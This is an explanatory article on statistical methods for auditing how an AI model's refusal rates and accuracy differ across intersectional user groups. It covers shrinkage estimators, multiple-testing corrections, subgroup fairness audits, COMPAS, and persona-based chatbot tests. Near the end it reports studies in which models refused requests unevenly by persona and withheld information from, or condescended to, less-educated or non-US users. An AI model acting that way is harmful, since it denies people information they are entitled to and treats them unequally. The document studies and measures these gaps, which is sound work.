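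Unlike the empirical Bayes weight, this weight is the same for every group, regardless of how many cases the group has. Stein's guarantee also applies only to the total error across all groups, so the error for one group can increase if the combined error for the others falls by more.

### Using the attributes

Both formulas pull the older women's rate towards the overall average, which is a poor target if the model refuses everyone who writes in Hindi more often. Structured regression, the method that Herlihy and colleagues propose, builds a prediction for each group from its attributes:

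μₐ = θ₀ + θ · φₐ

Here φₐ is a list of features describing group *a*, and θ contains a coefficient for each feature. The features include a yes-or-no indicator for each attribute value, such as "writes in Hindi", and another for each complete intersection. The chatbot team would have nine indicators for attribute values and 24 for intersections. It could add other features that might explain differences between groups, such as the average length of a group's prompts.

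In the running example, the rates for women, older users and people writing in Hindi exceed the overall rate by a combined total of only about 2 points, so adding up the separate attributes predicts about 7% for the older women. The remaining 5.5 points of their observed rate would have to come from the indicator for their intersection.

With an indicator for every group, the regression could reproduce all the observed rates exactly, including their errors. To prevent this, structured regression uses the *lasso*, which penalizes large coefficients. It chooses the coefficients that minimize

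Σ (θ₀ + θ · φₐ − Zₐ)² / σₐ² + λ × (sum of the absolute values of θ)

Dividing by σₐ² gives more weight to groups with more cases. The penalty sets a coefficient to zero unless the coefficient improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. The estimates equal the observed rates when λ is zero, and every group gets the same weighted average when λ is very large. Herlihy and colleagues choose λ by tenfold *cross-validation*. They fit the regression on nine-tenths of the data, check its predictions on the remaining tenth, repeat this until each tenth has been held out once, and keep the value of λ that predicts best.

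They tested the method on records of diabetes patients from 130 US hospitals. They trained a simple model to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days, and set aside 73,988 admissions to measure its true performance for each group. They then drew samples of 5,000 and tried to estimate the true figures for 32 groups defined by race, age and gender. In a sample of this size, eight groups had fewer than 10 cases and nearly half had fewer than 25.

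Across 20 samples and six performance measures, structured regression, James–Stein and empirical Bayes were all much more accurate than the observed rates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The three methods were similarly accurate, so most of the gain came from shrinkage rather than the choice of method. Structured regression tended to be best for small groups, and empirical Bayes was marginally best for large ones. Structured regression also produced intervals up to 20% narrower than the standard ones, and they contained the true value about as often as they should. Narrowing a standard interval by 20% would take about 56% more data.

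### Is the harm more than the sum of its parts?

The same framework can test whether an intersection has a problem that the separate attributes don't explain. The team fits one regression with only the separate attributes and another that adds interactions between them, then uses an F-test to check whether the interactions reduce the error by more than chance would. If they do, the harm may be *super-additive*, meaning that older women writing in Hindi fare worse than the combined effects of age, gender and language would predict. Extra training data in Hindi might fix an additive problem but not a super-additive one.

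Herlihy and colleagues tried these tests on artificial data with known answers. The test correctly detected an interaction between age and race when there was one, and found no significant evidence of one when their effects simply added up. But in a third dataset, where the true rates depended only on patients' number of diagnoses, the test also reported a strong interaction between age and race. A significant result therefore justifies further investigation but doesn't prove intersectional harm.

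In the real diabetes data, the tests detected no variation between groups in the false negative rate, the share of returning patients the program missed. The intervals were so wide that Herlihy and colleagues called the result inconclusive rather than evidence of equal treatment.

Their second study used recordings that Koenecke and colleagues had collected to compare speech recognition systems from Google, IBM, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple. It had 4,282 snippets but only 105 speakers, about 41 snippets each. The interaction between race and gender was highly significant when the analysis treated every snippet as independent, but not when it averaged each speaker's snippets first. The separate effects of race and gender remained significant after averaging. Both attributes therefore matter, but 105 speakers are too few to determine whether their combination does.

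### SureMap

Structured regression applies one penalty, λ, to every kind of feature. If language matters a great deal and gender hardly at all, it would make sense to shrink gender differences more. Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, allow for this by giving each attribute, and each combination of attributes, its own expected amount of variation. With two attributes, they model a group's true rate as

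μ = θ + τ₀ζ₀ + τ₁ζ(age) + τ₂ζ(language) + τ₁₂ζ(age and language)

The starting value θ can be zero or come from other data. Each ζ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, and groups with the same attribute share the same draw. For example, all groups that write in Hindi have the same ζ(language). The τ values set how large each kind of effect tends to be.

This assumption, called a *prior*, determines how much one group's results affect another's estimate. Results for older men writing in Hindi affect the estimate for older women writing in Hindi more than results for young men writing in English do, because the two Hindi groups share more effects. With three attributes, this prior requires choosing eight τ values, while a prior that allowed any pattern of relationships among 24 groups would require 300 values.

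To choose the τ values, Khodak and colleagues use *Stein's unbiased risk estimate*, which approximates the error of a set of estimates without knowing the true rates. Up to a constant factor, it is

Σ (estimateₐ − Zₐ)² / σₐ² − K + 2 × Σ (sensitivity of estimateₐ to Zₐ)

The first term penalizes estimates that are far from the observed rates, and the last penalizes estimates that closely follow fluctuations in those rates. Sensitivity is 1 when the estimate is the observed rate and 0 when it is a fixed value. For the 24 counts in the running example, the observed rates score 0 − 24 + 48 = 24. Giving every group 5% scores 21 − 24 + 0 = −3, which is better because it is lower. The score is a noisy estimate of the true error, so it can be negative even though the true error can't. This approach uses all the data at once, whereas cross-validation has to hold some back.

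SureMap was significantly more accurate than structured regression and a James–Stein estimator on the diabetes data and on a test of Llama 3's predictions of people's incomes. It did about as well as James–Stein on a speech recognition test. Most of its advantage came from the overall average and its effects for individual attributes. Adding effects for pairs of attributes made it slightly worse in a test on US census data.

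The larger gains came from other organizations' data. Several companies often buy the same AI model and each test it on their own users. SureMap can use the other companies' results to set θ, and needs only their group averages and case counts. On data from 49 US states and Puerto Rico, this typically halved the error compared with the observed rates, though it increased the error for two of the 50. On 20 sets of speech recordings, it cut the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5. It helped with as few as two datasets.

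A developer could try the same thing with tests of its earlier models, which would also help in choosing τ, but a new model may have a new fault. These figures are also weaker evidence for the very smallest groups, because Khodak and colleagues left out groups with fewer than 40 cases in the full data when they measured accuracy.

### Why pooled intervals can be too narrow

A shrunken estimate varies little when the test is repeated, so an interval based only on that variation is too narrow. For the older women, the estimate of 6.9% would have a standard deviation of 0.25 × 3.4, or about 0.9 points, across repetitions, giving a simple 95% interval of 5.2% to 8.6%. Across many groups, intervals like this would contain the true rate only about 67% of the time, because they leave out the bias from shrinkage. The empirical Bayes interval includes both sources of error and is 3.5% to 10.3%, assuming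 τ is 2 points.

An earlier pooling method seems to have had this problem. In *Model-based metrics*, Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) work with programs that give each person a score, such as a risk of heart disease. They fit a statistical model of how scores are distributed, given a person's group, true outcome and other characteristics. They then use the model to simulate many scores for each group, and can calculate any measure of performance from the simulated data. One fitted model therefore works for every measure, whereas structured regression needs a new model for each. But the method requires scores, so it doesn't directly apply to a chatbot that only refuses or answers.

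Miller and colleagues found that the method was often more accurate than the observed rates in small groups, but that its intervals contained the true value slightly less often than intended. On the diabetes data, Herlihy and colleagues found that its intervals were the narrowest of the three methods they compared but contained the true value much less often than intended. The likely reason is that a bootstrap measures how much a pooled estimate varies but not how far its average is from the truth. The version they tested also had no indicators for complete intersections, so it could not fully adapt to an unusual group even with plenty of data.

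Lasso estimates are also biased, so structured regression needs a special procedure to compute its intervals. The lasso first selects the features that matter. A second regression then penalizes only the features the lasso dropped, which removes much of the bias from the estimates for the selected features. Bootstrapping the second regression's residuals gives the interval.

### When one group really is much worse

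Suppose the model refuses 15% of harmless requests from older women writing in Hindi and 5% from everyone else, perhaps because it misreads a polite phrase that only those women use. Its refusal rates for women, older users and people writing in Hindi in general would not predict this gap.

The 24 true rates in this case have a standard deviation of almost exactly 2 points, the same as when all the groups differ a little. τ alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, so empirical Bayes applies the same weight of 0.25 in both. The table shows what would happen to the older women's estimate over many tests with 40 prompts.

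| | Observed rate | Empirical Bayes, with τ of 2 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average estimate (true rate: 15%) | 15% | 7.5% |
| Typical error | 5.6 points | 7.6 points |
| Chance that the estimate is 10% or more | 87% | 7% |
| Chance that the 95% interval contains the true rate | 96% | under 1% |

Shrinkage still reduces the total error across the 24 groups, but it increases the error for the one group that a test for intersectional harm is most meant to find. The last row is the most worrying. Khodak and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are biased towards less disparity and advise readers to examine the intervals as well. But intervals can contain the true rate 95% of the time on average over all groups and still almost always miss it for the exceptional one. The good results for structured regression's intervals on the diabetes data were also averages over all groups.

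Adding attributes doesn't remove the problem. The lasso keeps a coefficient for this intersection only if the 40 prompts provide enough evidence to outweigh the penalty. Without that coefficient, more data won't help. When Miller and colleagues simulated 10,000 patients with real interactions between attributes, a model that only added up the attributes' separate effects had much larger errors than the raw figures, even for some of the bigger groups.

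They recommend checking how well the statistical model predicts held-out cases within each group, and using the raw estimate for any group where it predicts poorly. In their simulation, this check detected the failure. The check is less likely to work for a group with 40 prompts and a few refusals, because the held-out portion might contain one refusal or none.

Another safeguard is to limit how far shrinkage can move any one estimate, as the statisticians Efron and Morris proposed in the early 1970s. With a limit of one standard error, the older women's observed 12.5% could not fall below about 9%. The team can also report both estimates: 12.5% from the group's own data, with an interval of 5.5% to 26%, and 6.9% after pooling. Readers can then see that the reassuring figure depends on assuming that this group resembles the others.

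Relying on raw rates alone can also mislead, because it produces false alarms. If the other 23 groups have true rates of 5%, about three of them will have an observed rate of 10% or more by chance. The pooled estimates would almost never produce such a false alarm.

The best response is to collect more data where the two estimates disagree. If the team increases the older women's prompts from 40 to 400, the pooled estimate will average 12.7%, and the chance that it reaches 10% will rise from 7% to 98%. Miller and colleagues suggest using pooled estimates to identify the groups that need more data. But when every group has 40 prompts and the same shrinkage target, pooling doesn't change the ranking, so the raw rates would identify the same group. Pooling is more useful for this purpose when group sizes differ, because it stops the smallest groups from dominating the list by chance.

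*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) automates a similar process for language model tests. Its method uses partially pooled estimates, stops repeating prompts on which a model behaves consistently, and puts the remaining effort into the more uncertain ones. A team that adapted this to user groups would need a minimum number of prompts per group, because the test might otherwise stop early for a group that had few refusals at first by luck.

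### Use in language model tests

Since 2025, several research groups have applied *hierarchical models*, the family that includes empirical Bayes, to language models. Most of this work concerns capabilities. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that can handle tests with 20 or fewer data points. The software can model counts of successes and failures directly instead of assuming a bell curve, which helps when refusals are rare. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) pools results across related subject areas. NIST, the US standards agency, analyzed 22 language models in a similar way. According to its *New Report* (2026), hierarchical models often give narrower intervals but require more assumptions, and AI evaluators don't yet commonly use them.

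A few studies apply Bayesian methods to safety. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) estimates how often one small OpenAI model refuses 100 harmful prompts. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) fits a hierarchical model to refusals and harmful answers, but it compares the contexts in which a model receives a request, not the people who send it. It also notes that its approximate calculation makes the intervals too narrow in small samples.

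The closest work on groups, *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026), analyzed the accuracy of seven models on 15 benchmarks in 63 languages. Accuracy in a language typically differed from the average by 8 to 9 percentage points. Features such as a language's script, family and distance from English explained 79% of this variance on tests of understanding and 92% on tests of reasoning. The models also tended to be less accurate in the same languages. If refusals followed similar patterns, a team could predict a language's refusal rate fairly well from related languages and from other models, but no one has shown that they do.

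None of these studies estimates a safety performance gap between groups of users, but figures from *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark, can illustrate a simple application. GPT-4o refused 16 of 3,600 questions (0.44%), with 400 questions in each of nine languages. Eight of the refusals were in Zulu (2.0%) and six in Swahili (1.5%). The languages differ by much more than chance would produce, so the empirical Bayes formula gives a τ of about 0.7 points and a weight of about 0.8. The estimates therefore fall only slightly, to 1.7% for Zulu and 1.3% for Swahili.

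Even this result assumes that all nine languages have the same sampling variance, which is doubtful. At a true rate of 2%, the variance would be more than four times the shared value. Using the larger variance for Zulu would reduce its estimate to 1.2%. A model of the counts themselves, such as the models in *HiBayES*, would remove the need to choose a variance.

Newer models refuse fewer questions. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of them, about two of 3,600, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. With so few refusals, any pooling method will give every language nearly the same rate, and only a much larger test could show whether one language's rate differs from the rest.

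## Checking many groups at once

A team with an estimate for each of 24 groups still has to decide which gaps to act on. Suppose it tests each group separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. If the model treats all the groups alike and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁴ = 71%

With 100 groups, the chance of at least one false alarm would be over 99%. The older women's 5 refusals in 40 would trigger a test like this, so the team needs a rule that accounts for the number of groups it checks.

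### Any false alarm, or a share of false alarms

The strictest approach limits the *family-wise error rate*, which is the chance of at least one false alarm. The *Bonferroni correction* does this by dividing the acceptable risk by the number of tests. To keep the overall risk below 5%, the team would flag a group only if its p-value is at most 5%/24, or 0.21%. The p-value here is the chance of seeing at least as many refusals as the group had if its true rate were 5%. Five refusals give a p-value of 4.8%, so a group would need at least eight to be flagged.

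A more lenient approach limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flags that are false. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, published in 1995. With 24 groups and a limit of 10%, it works as follows:

1. Sort the groups' p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k/24 × 10%.
3. Flag the k groups with the smallest p-values, or none if there is no such k.

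In the running example, the older women have the smallest p-value, 4.8%, which is above the 0.42% limit for k = 1. The next two groups have four refusals each and p-values of 13.8%, far above their limits. None of the other groups qualifies either, so the procedure flags no groups.

The table compares the rules. The third column assumes that all 24 true rates are 5%, and the last column assumes that one group's true rate is 15% and the rest are 5%.

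| Rule | Refusals needed to flag a single group | Chance of any false alarm | Chance of flagging the 15% group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each group separately, 5% | 5 of 40 | 69% | 74% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 10% | 7 of 40 | 8% | 39% |
| Bonferroni, 5% | 8 of 40 | 2% | 24% |

When only one group stands out, Benjamini–Hochberg is no more lenient than Bonferroni at the same level, since both compare the smallest p-value with 10%/24. It can flag more groups when several stand out together. If four groups had six refusals each, it would flag all four, while Bonferroni at 10% would flag none.

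The false discovery rate is an average over many audits, so the share of false flags in any one audit could be above or below 10%. The rate also depends on which groups the auditor tests. If a model refuses Hindi speakers more often, an auditor could test nine overlapping groups of Hindi speakers and flag them all correctly. A tenth flag could then be false without pushing the share above 10%.

Groups often overlap. The chatbot team might test broader groups such as "women" and "women writing in Hindi" as well as the 24 complete combinations, for a total of 59 groups. Bonferroni remains valid however much the groups overlap, but it becomes stricter than necessary. Benjamini–Hochberg requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a particular way.

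### Weighting each gap by group size

With more attributes, there are soon too many groups to list. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) wanted audits to cover all of them. Their motivating example is a program that approves only Black men and white women. It approves half the men, half the women, half the Black people and half the white people, but rejects every Black woman and every white man.

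No imperfect program can be fair to every conceivable group, because one could always define a group as "the people it got wrong". Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the audit to groups that a simple rule on protected attributes can describe. In one experiment, the rule was a weighted score of 18 attributes with a cut-off, which allows infinitely many groups. They then multiply each gap by the group's size:

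group's share of the population × |group's rate − overall rate| ≤ tolerance

Weighting each group's result by its share of the cases keeps small groups from dominating the results by chance. If a group makes up a share α of n cases, the standard error of its rate is proportional to 1/√(αn). Multiplying by α makes it proportional to √(α/n), which is never larger than the 1/√n for the whole dataset. With d yes-or-no attributes there are 2ᵈ combinations, but the data needed for a given accuracy grows only in proportion to d.

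Finding the worst group is harder. Kearns and colleagues proved that it is equivalent to *agnostic learning*, the problem of finding the best rule of a given type when no such rule fits the data perfectly. An auditor is in effect training a second model to predict, from protected attributes alone, whom the audited model treats badly. No known method always does this efficiently, even for simple rules. Ordinary machine learning often works in practice, but it can miss violations. *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) gives an efficient method for some groups defined by simple rules, but it requires attributes that follow a bell curve, and gender and language don't. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (Boxer et al., 2026) instead searches for the one subgroup with the most significant bias compared with its counterpart outside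 the protected class, and reports substantially higher statistical power than similar audits. These methods aren't needed for 24 groups, because a computer can check each one.

#### The objection from small groups

Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) object in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* that the weighting lowers the standard for the groups that most need protection. Because a gap between two rates can't exceed 1, a tolerance of 0.01 means that any group making up less than 1% of the data passes, however badly the model treats it. Each of the chatbot team's groups makes up 1/24 of the data, so the same tolerance would allow a gap of 24 percentage points. If the overall refusal rate is 5%, the model could refuse older women writing in Hindi 29% of the time and still pass. For women as a whole, who make up half the data, the largest allowed gap would be 2 points.

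They also object that the rule can penalize a developer for collecting data. They imagine a program that is right 85% of the time overall and 15% of the time for one group, a gap of 0.7. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its weighted gap is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. If the developer collects more data and the group's share rises to 20%, the weighted gap is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 (the paper misprints this as 0.014). At any tolerance between 0.007 and 0.14, the same program passes before the new data arrive and fails afterwards.

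The example's overall accuracy also needs correcting. It can't be 85% if a fifth of the cases have an accuracy of 15%, even if the program gets all the others right. If the other groups' accuracy stays the same, overall accuracy falls to about 72% and the weighted gap becomes 0.11. The verdict still reverses for a wide range of tolerances.

The same thing could happen to the chatbot team. The older women's weighted gap is now 7.5 points divided by 24, or 0.3 points. If the team adds 400 prompts for this group and the model again refuses 12.5%, the group will make up about a third of the data and its weighted gap will rise to 1.7 points. With a tolerance of 1 point, the model would pass if the team stopped testing now and fail if it added those prompts.

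Himmelreich and colleagues also checked this on real datasets by adding members of small groups a tenth at a time. In two of the four datasets they describe in detail, every small group's weighted gap grew. In the other two, most groups' gaps rose at least at first. When they enlarged the whole dataset instead, the weighted gaps stayed level or fell.

An auditor could avoid this problem by weighting each group by its share of the population, as in Kearns and colleagues' definition, instead of its share of the test data. Extra prompts would then change only the precision of the estimates. But the smallest groups would still have no protection. Himmelreich and colleagues prefer to hold every group to the same minimum standard and use a statistical test to allow for chance, though their test does not account for the number of groups.

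### Flagging and certifying

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) also uses one standard for all groups. It separates two tasks that need different tests. *Flagging* a group means declaring that its gap exceeds a tolerance, so the test has to rule out any gap within the tolerance. *Certifying* a group as within the tolerance requires a test that rules out any larger gap. A group with too little data is neither flagged nor certified.

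Flagging and certifying also call for different error control. Cherian and Candès consider a false certificate worse than a false flag, because a flag leads to further investigation while a certificate may end it. They therefore limit the false discovery rate for flags, but for certificates they limit the chance of issuing even one that is false.

Suppose the chatbot team accepts a gap of up to 5 points, which makes 10% the highest acceptable refusal rate. The table shows the possible verdicts with 40 prompts, calculated from exact probabilities. In the last column, flags use Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% (for the case where only one group stands out), and certificates use Bonferroni at 5%.

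| Verdict | Group tested alone, 5% | All 24 groups tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certified | 0 refusals | Not possible |
| Undecided | 1 to 7 refusals | 0 to 10 refusals |
| Flagged | 8 or more refusals | 11 or more refusals |

In the running example, all 24 groups would be undecided, including the three with no refusals. Even if the model refused one group 25% of the time, the team would flag that group in only 42% of tests. The team would need about 435 prompts for a particular group to have an 80% chance of certifying it if its true refusal rate were 5%.

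#### The rescaled bootstrap

Bonferroni ignores the fact that overlapping groups share data. Cherian and Candès use the bootstrap to take account of it and to produce margins of error that hold for all groups at once:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the test data, with replacement.
2. For each group, measure how far the gap in the new sample is from the gap in the original data.
3. Rescale these errors to make groups of different sizes comparable, and record the largest.
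4. Repeat this several hundred times and find the value that the largest error stays below in 95% of the samples.
5. Undo the rescaling to get a margin of error for each group.

Adding the margin to the observed gap gives an upper bound. If the bound is below the tolerance, the auditor can certify the group.

The rescaling is the difficult part. Without it, errors in the smallest groups would give every group the same very wide margin. Multiplying each error by the square of the group's share of the data prevents this, but makes the margins for small groups too wide to be useful. Cherian and Candès choose a scale that makes the margin shrink with the square root of the group's size, as in an ordinary confidence interval. Below a minimum share, such as 1% of the data, the margin grows faster as groups get smaller. A group with half the minimum share gets a margin 2.8 times as wide as the square-root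 rule would give.

They also recommend using one variance for all groups, because separate estimates can make the bounds unreliable. In the running example, a group with 1 refusal in 40 has an estimated standard error of 2.5 points, so the 10% limit looks three standard errors away and the group seems safe to certify. But in 8% of such tests, a group with a true rate of 10% will have at most one refusal.

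To flag groups, Cherian and Candès compute a p-value for each group from the bootstrap and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. They prove that this works for yes-or-no outcomes such as refusals, even if the groups overlap, when there is enough data and the auditor knows the overall rate. Cherian and Candès expect the method to still work when the auditor has to estimate that rate, as is the case in practice.

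Their simulations suggest how much data is enough. In the hardest case for certificates, where every group was exactly at the limit, the intended error rate was 10%, but at least one false certificate appeared in 14.5% of trials with 100 cases in total, 17% with 400 and 9.5% with 1,600. In a different setup, the share of deserving groups that received a certificate rose from 14.5% with 100 cases to 71% with 1,600. Flags were more reliable. In the journal version, Cherian and Candès tested predictions of Californians' incomes for 89 groups defined by age, race and gender. The share of false flags stayed below 5% in every test, against a limit of 10%, partly because most groups were well within the tolerance.

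### The COMPAS audit

Cherian and Candès applied both methods to COMPAS, a program that scores US defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica found that COMPAS was more likely to wrongly rate defendants as high-risk if they were Black than if they were white. Cherian and Candès divided the 6,781 people in ProPublica's data into 58 overlapping groups by race, sex and age.

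The outcome was the false positive rate, the share of people rated high-risk among those who did not reoffend within two years. The audit flagged groups whose rate was more than 5 percentage points above average, with a false discovery rate of 10%. Among Black defendants, it found the problem in the younger groups. It also flagged nearly every group under 25, regardless of race. An audit by race alone would have missed how far the problem extended to young people of all races.

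Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, had argued for a different measure, the share of people rated high-risk who go on to reoffend. Cherian and Candès found with 90% confidence that this share was at least 1.87 points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, which supports the company's claim that the ratings were no less accurate for Black defendants. But the audit flagged three groups for whom a high-risk rating was at least 5 points less accurate than average: women, women under 25 and white women under 25. Each group contains the next, so the three flags may reflect one problem among young white women.

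The result depends heavily on which outcome the auditor picks, as it did with the invented figures in the first section. COMPAS also offers more favorable conditions than most chatbot tests, because it has seven times as many cases as the running example and wrong high-risk ratings are far more common than needless refusals.

### Testing against a tolerance

Two papers from 2026 replace the bootstrap with *empirical likelihood*. This method gives every test case a weight and asks how unequal the weights must be for the data to show a particular gap. If the weights have to be very unequal, the data are hard to reconcile with that gap. With n cases and weights pᵢ that add up to 1, the test statistic is the smallest possible value of

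−2 × Σ log(n × pᵢ)

For example, each of the older women's 40 prompts starts with a weight of 2.5%. Bringing their refusal rate down from 12.5% to 5% requires a weight of 1% on each of the five refusals and 2.7% on each of the 35 answers. The statistic is then 3.4. In large samples it follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives a p-value of about 3%. The exact value is 4.8%, so the approximation overstates the evidence in a cell of this size.

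*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared empirical likelihood with the bootstrap in simulations with 2 to 10 groups and at least 200 cases per group. The 95% regions from empirical likelihood contained the true gaps in about 94% to 95% of trials, compared with 89% to 93% for the bootstrap. However, the paper tested Cherian and Candès's basic version of the bootstrap, not the rescaled one. A simplified form of empirical likelihood was over a thousand times faster than the bootstrap, but its coverage fell to 91% with ten groups of 200 cases.

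The weakness of this February paper is that it certifies a model as fair whenever the test fails to reject a gap of exactly zero, so a developer with very little data will usually pass. With 40 prompts and an overall rate of 5%, a group with a true rate of 10% would pass nearly four times in five. But even a trivial gap would fail with enough data.

*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, October 2026) tests whether a gap exceeds a tolerance, rather than whether a gap exists. On the COMPAS data, they found with 90% confidence that a high-risk rating was at least 2.51 points more accurate for Black defendants than for white ones. This would establish a violation if the tolerance were 1 point, but not if it were 3. Their bound is higher than the bootstrap's 1.87 points, but they used 2,174 people and the bootstrap used 2,525, so the comparison doesn't show that their method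 is better.

#### Formal findings and early warnings

The October paper distinguishes two reasons for running such a test, which it calls "violation certification" and "sensitivity screening". Violation certification is for an auditor who will formally accuse a developer of a violation and therefore needs strong protection against false alarms. Despite its name, it is a strict form of flagging and does not certify that a group is treated well. Sensitivity screening is for a team looking for early signs of trouble, which may prefer extra alarms to missed gaps.

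For formal findings, Tang and colleagues set the false alarm rate at 5% for a group whose gap exactly equals the tolerance, since that is the acceptable gap most likely to be flagged by mistake. With enough data, groups with smaller gaps are almost never flagged.

The screening method splits each group's cases into two halves and pairs them up. The test statistic always includes a part based on the differences between the halves. It includes another part, based on their sums, only when the sums suggest that the gap is above the tolerance. The method has a basic version and a more sensitive one.

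The simulation used 1,000 cases in 26 groups, or about 38 per group, which is close to the running example. It combined each test with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5%. The table shows results for outcomes that follow a bell curve.

| True gap in all 26 groups | What the figures show | Formal test | Basic screening | Sensitive screening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | Chance of any false flag | 0% | 23% | 30% |
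| Exactly at the tolerance | Chance of any false flag | 5% | 27% | 90% |
| 0.2 standard deviations above it | Share of groups flagged | 12% | 18% | 46% |
| 0.5 standard deviations above it | Share of groups flagged | 91% | 89% | 95% |

For refusal rates near 10%, 0.2 standard deviations is about 6 percentage points and 0.5 is about 15. The formal test therefore misses most moderate violations in cells of this size. The figures also overstate how well the test would detect violations in a chatbot, because refusals are rarer and more skewed than these outcomes and Benjamini–Hochberg is most lenient when every group has a violation.

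The screening tests find more, but part of their sensitivity comes from noise. The difference between two random halves of a group contains no information about the group's gap, yet it can trigger an alarm by itself. This seems to have happened with the COMPAS data. For a group of 27 white women over 45, both screening tests rejected every possible gap, including the one observed.

An ordinary test with a looser threshold would be a better early warning than sensitive screening. With the paper's settings and enough data, sensitive screening has a false alarm rate of 12.6% for a single group exactly at the tolerance. If the formal test used 12.6% instead of 5%, then by the paper's formulas it would detect a violation two standard errors above the tolerance 80% of the time, compared with 74% for sensitive screening. It would also raise almost no alarms about groups well within the tolerance.

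### Where small cells break the theory

The guarantees for the bootstrap and empirical likelihood apply as the amount of data grows. The guarantees for bootstrap flags and empirical likelihood also assume that no group's share of the data is close to zero and that outcomes vary within each group. In a small group, the observed outcomes may all be the same. If a group has no refusals, as with three groups in the running example, no set of weights can give it a refusal rate of 5%, so empirical likelihood has no solution for that rate. A one-sided test for high refusal rates can leave such groups unflagged, but the February paper's test for a gap of zero breaks down.

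In one part of their COMPAS analysis, Tang and colleagues left out six groups of women defined by race and age because each had fewer than eight people. An audit should list such groups as undecided, so that readers don't mistake them for groups that passed.

Exact calculations like those in the tables above avoid the approximation, but they can't make up for missing data. They also require independent cases. Near-copied prompts and repeated answers violate that requirement, and no correction for the number of groups fixes this.

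Since the chatbot team can write more prompts, it can use one test to find suspicious groups and another to check them. For audits with too many groups to list, Cherian and Candès similarly suggest using half the data to find suspicious groups and the other half to test them. If the team picks out the older women from the first test and gives them 400 new prompts, it is testing only one group and needs no correction. At a 5% false alarm rate, it would have about a 98.5% chance of detecting a true refusal rate of 10%. It has to leave the original 40 prompts out of the second test because it chose the group for its high count on them.

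The team would need more data to show that the gap exceeds a 5-point tolerance. If the true rate is 12.5%, it would have only a 47% chance of showing this with the 400 new prompts, and would need about 950 for an 80% chance.

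## Testing how a model treats different users before it has any

The methods above require the team to know which group each test request comes from. With simulated users, the team also has to decide how to signal that group to the model. The choice of signal can change the size of a gap, and in one 2026 experiment it changed which group fared worse.

| Signal | What it holds constant | What it mixes in | How realistic it is |
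| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated profile ("I'm a 70-year-old woman") | The request, word for word | The effect of announcing an identity, and any other details in the profile | Low, except when people explain their situation |
| Name | The request, word for word | The class, age, religion or nationality that the name suggests | Fairly high for emails and job applications, but many users never give a name |
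| Stored memory | The request and the rest of the conversation | Other facts in the memory | High for products that remember their users |
| Dialect | The meaning, if the rewriting is good | Formality, spelling, length and clarity | Depends on who writes it |
| Recruited people | Nothing, unless the team assigns the requests | Topics, writing skill and persistence | Highest |

Languages also differ in how much their grammar shows about the user. Hindi verbs agree with the speaker's gender, so a woman who writes "I want to know" uses a different ending from a man. In English, the team would have to add a name or a statement to indicate gender. Gender gaps in the two languages would then come from different signals, so the team couldn't safely compare them.

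### Stated profiles

For *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) sent more than 225,000 requests to GPT-3.5, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT. Each request followed a short introduction from a simulated user. ChatGPT wrote these introductions, five for each identity. Some requests were political, and others sought "censored" information, such as how people cheat on tests. The researchers kept only requests that the model refused for some but not all of 22 trial personas. The refusal rates are therefore much higher than in ordinary use, and the gaps probably are too.

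Refusals differed widely by the persona's politics. The model refused right-wing requests from 44% of conservative personas and 76% of liberal ones, and it refused left-wing requests from 68% of conservative personas and 40% of liberal ones. When asked for censored information, it refused younger personas more often than older ones, women more often than men, and Asian Americans more often than other ethnic groups. Some of those refusals may have been justified, so a lower refusal rate isn't clearly better treatment.

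Li and colleagues also compared different sets of introductions for the same identity. Two sets of Black personas, or two sets of white ones, got similar treatment on political requests but significantly different treatment on censored information. The gender gap for censored information (p = 0.02) could therefore come from the particular introductions rather than from gender.

Sending more requests wouldn't settle the matter. Suppose refusal rates vary between introductions for the same identity with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With five introductions per identity, the difference between two identities has a standard error of at least

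5 × √(2/5) = 3.2 points

however many requests follow each introduction. With 40 introductions, the minimum falls to 1.1 points. The chatbot team should therefore write a new profile for each of its 40 prompts instead of pasting the same one in front of all of them.

Profiles also carry more than the intended attribute. In the GPT-3.5 study, the women's introductions mentioned their gender and the men's didn't. The model also seemed to infer politics from other details. To measure this, the researchers listed each persona's refusal rates across all requests and calculated

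guardrail conservatism = correlation with conservative personas' rates − correlation with liberal personas' rates

By this measure, the model treated older personas as more conservative than younger ones, and white personas as the most conservative ethnic group. For fans of American football teams, the score correlated at 0.42 with the actual politics of each team's supporters. A racial gap on political requests might therefore come from the politics the model associates with each race.

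A user's profile can affect the quality of a model's answers as well as whether it refuses. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) describes an earlier study in which Poole-Dayan and colleagues put short biographies before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. The biographies varied the user's education, English proficiency and country. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B all gave less accurate answers to users who had less education, spoke weaker English or lived outside the United States. They also withheld information from these users and condescended to them more often.

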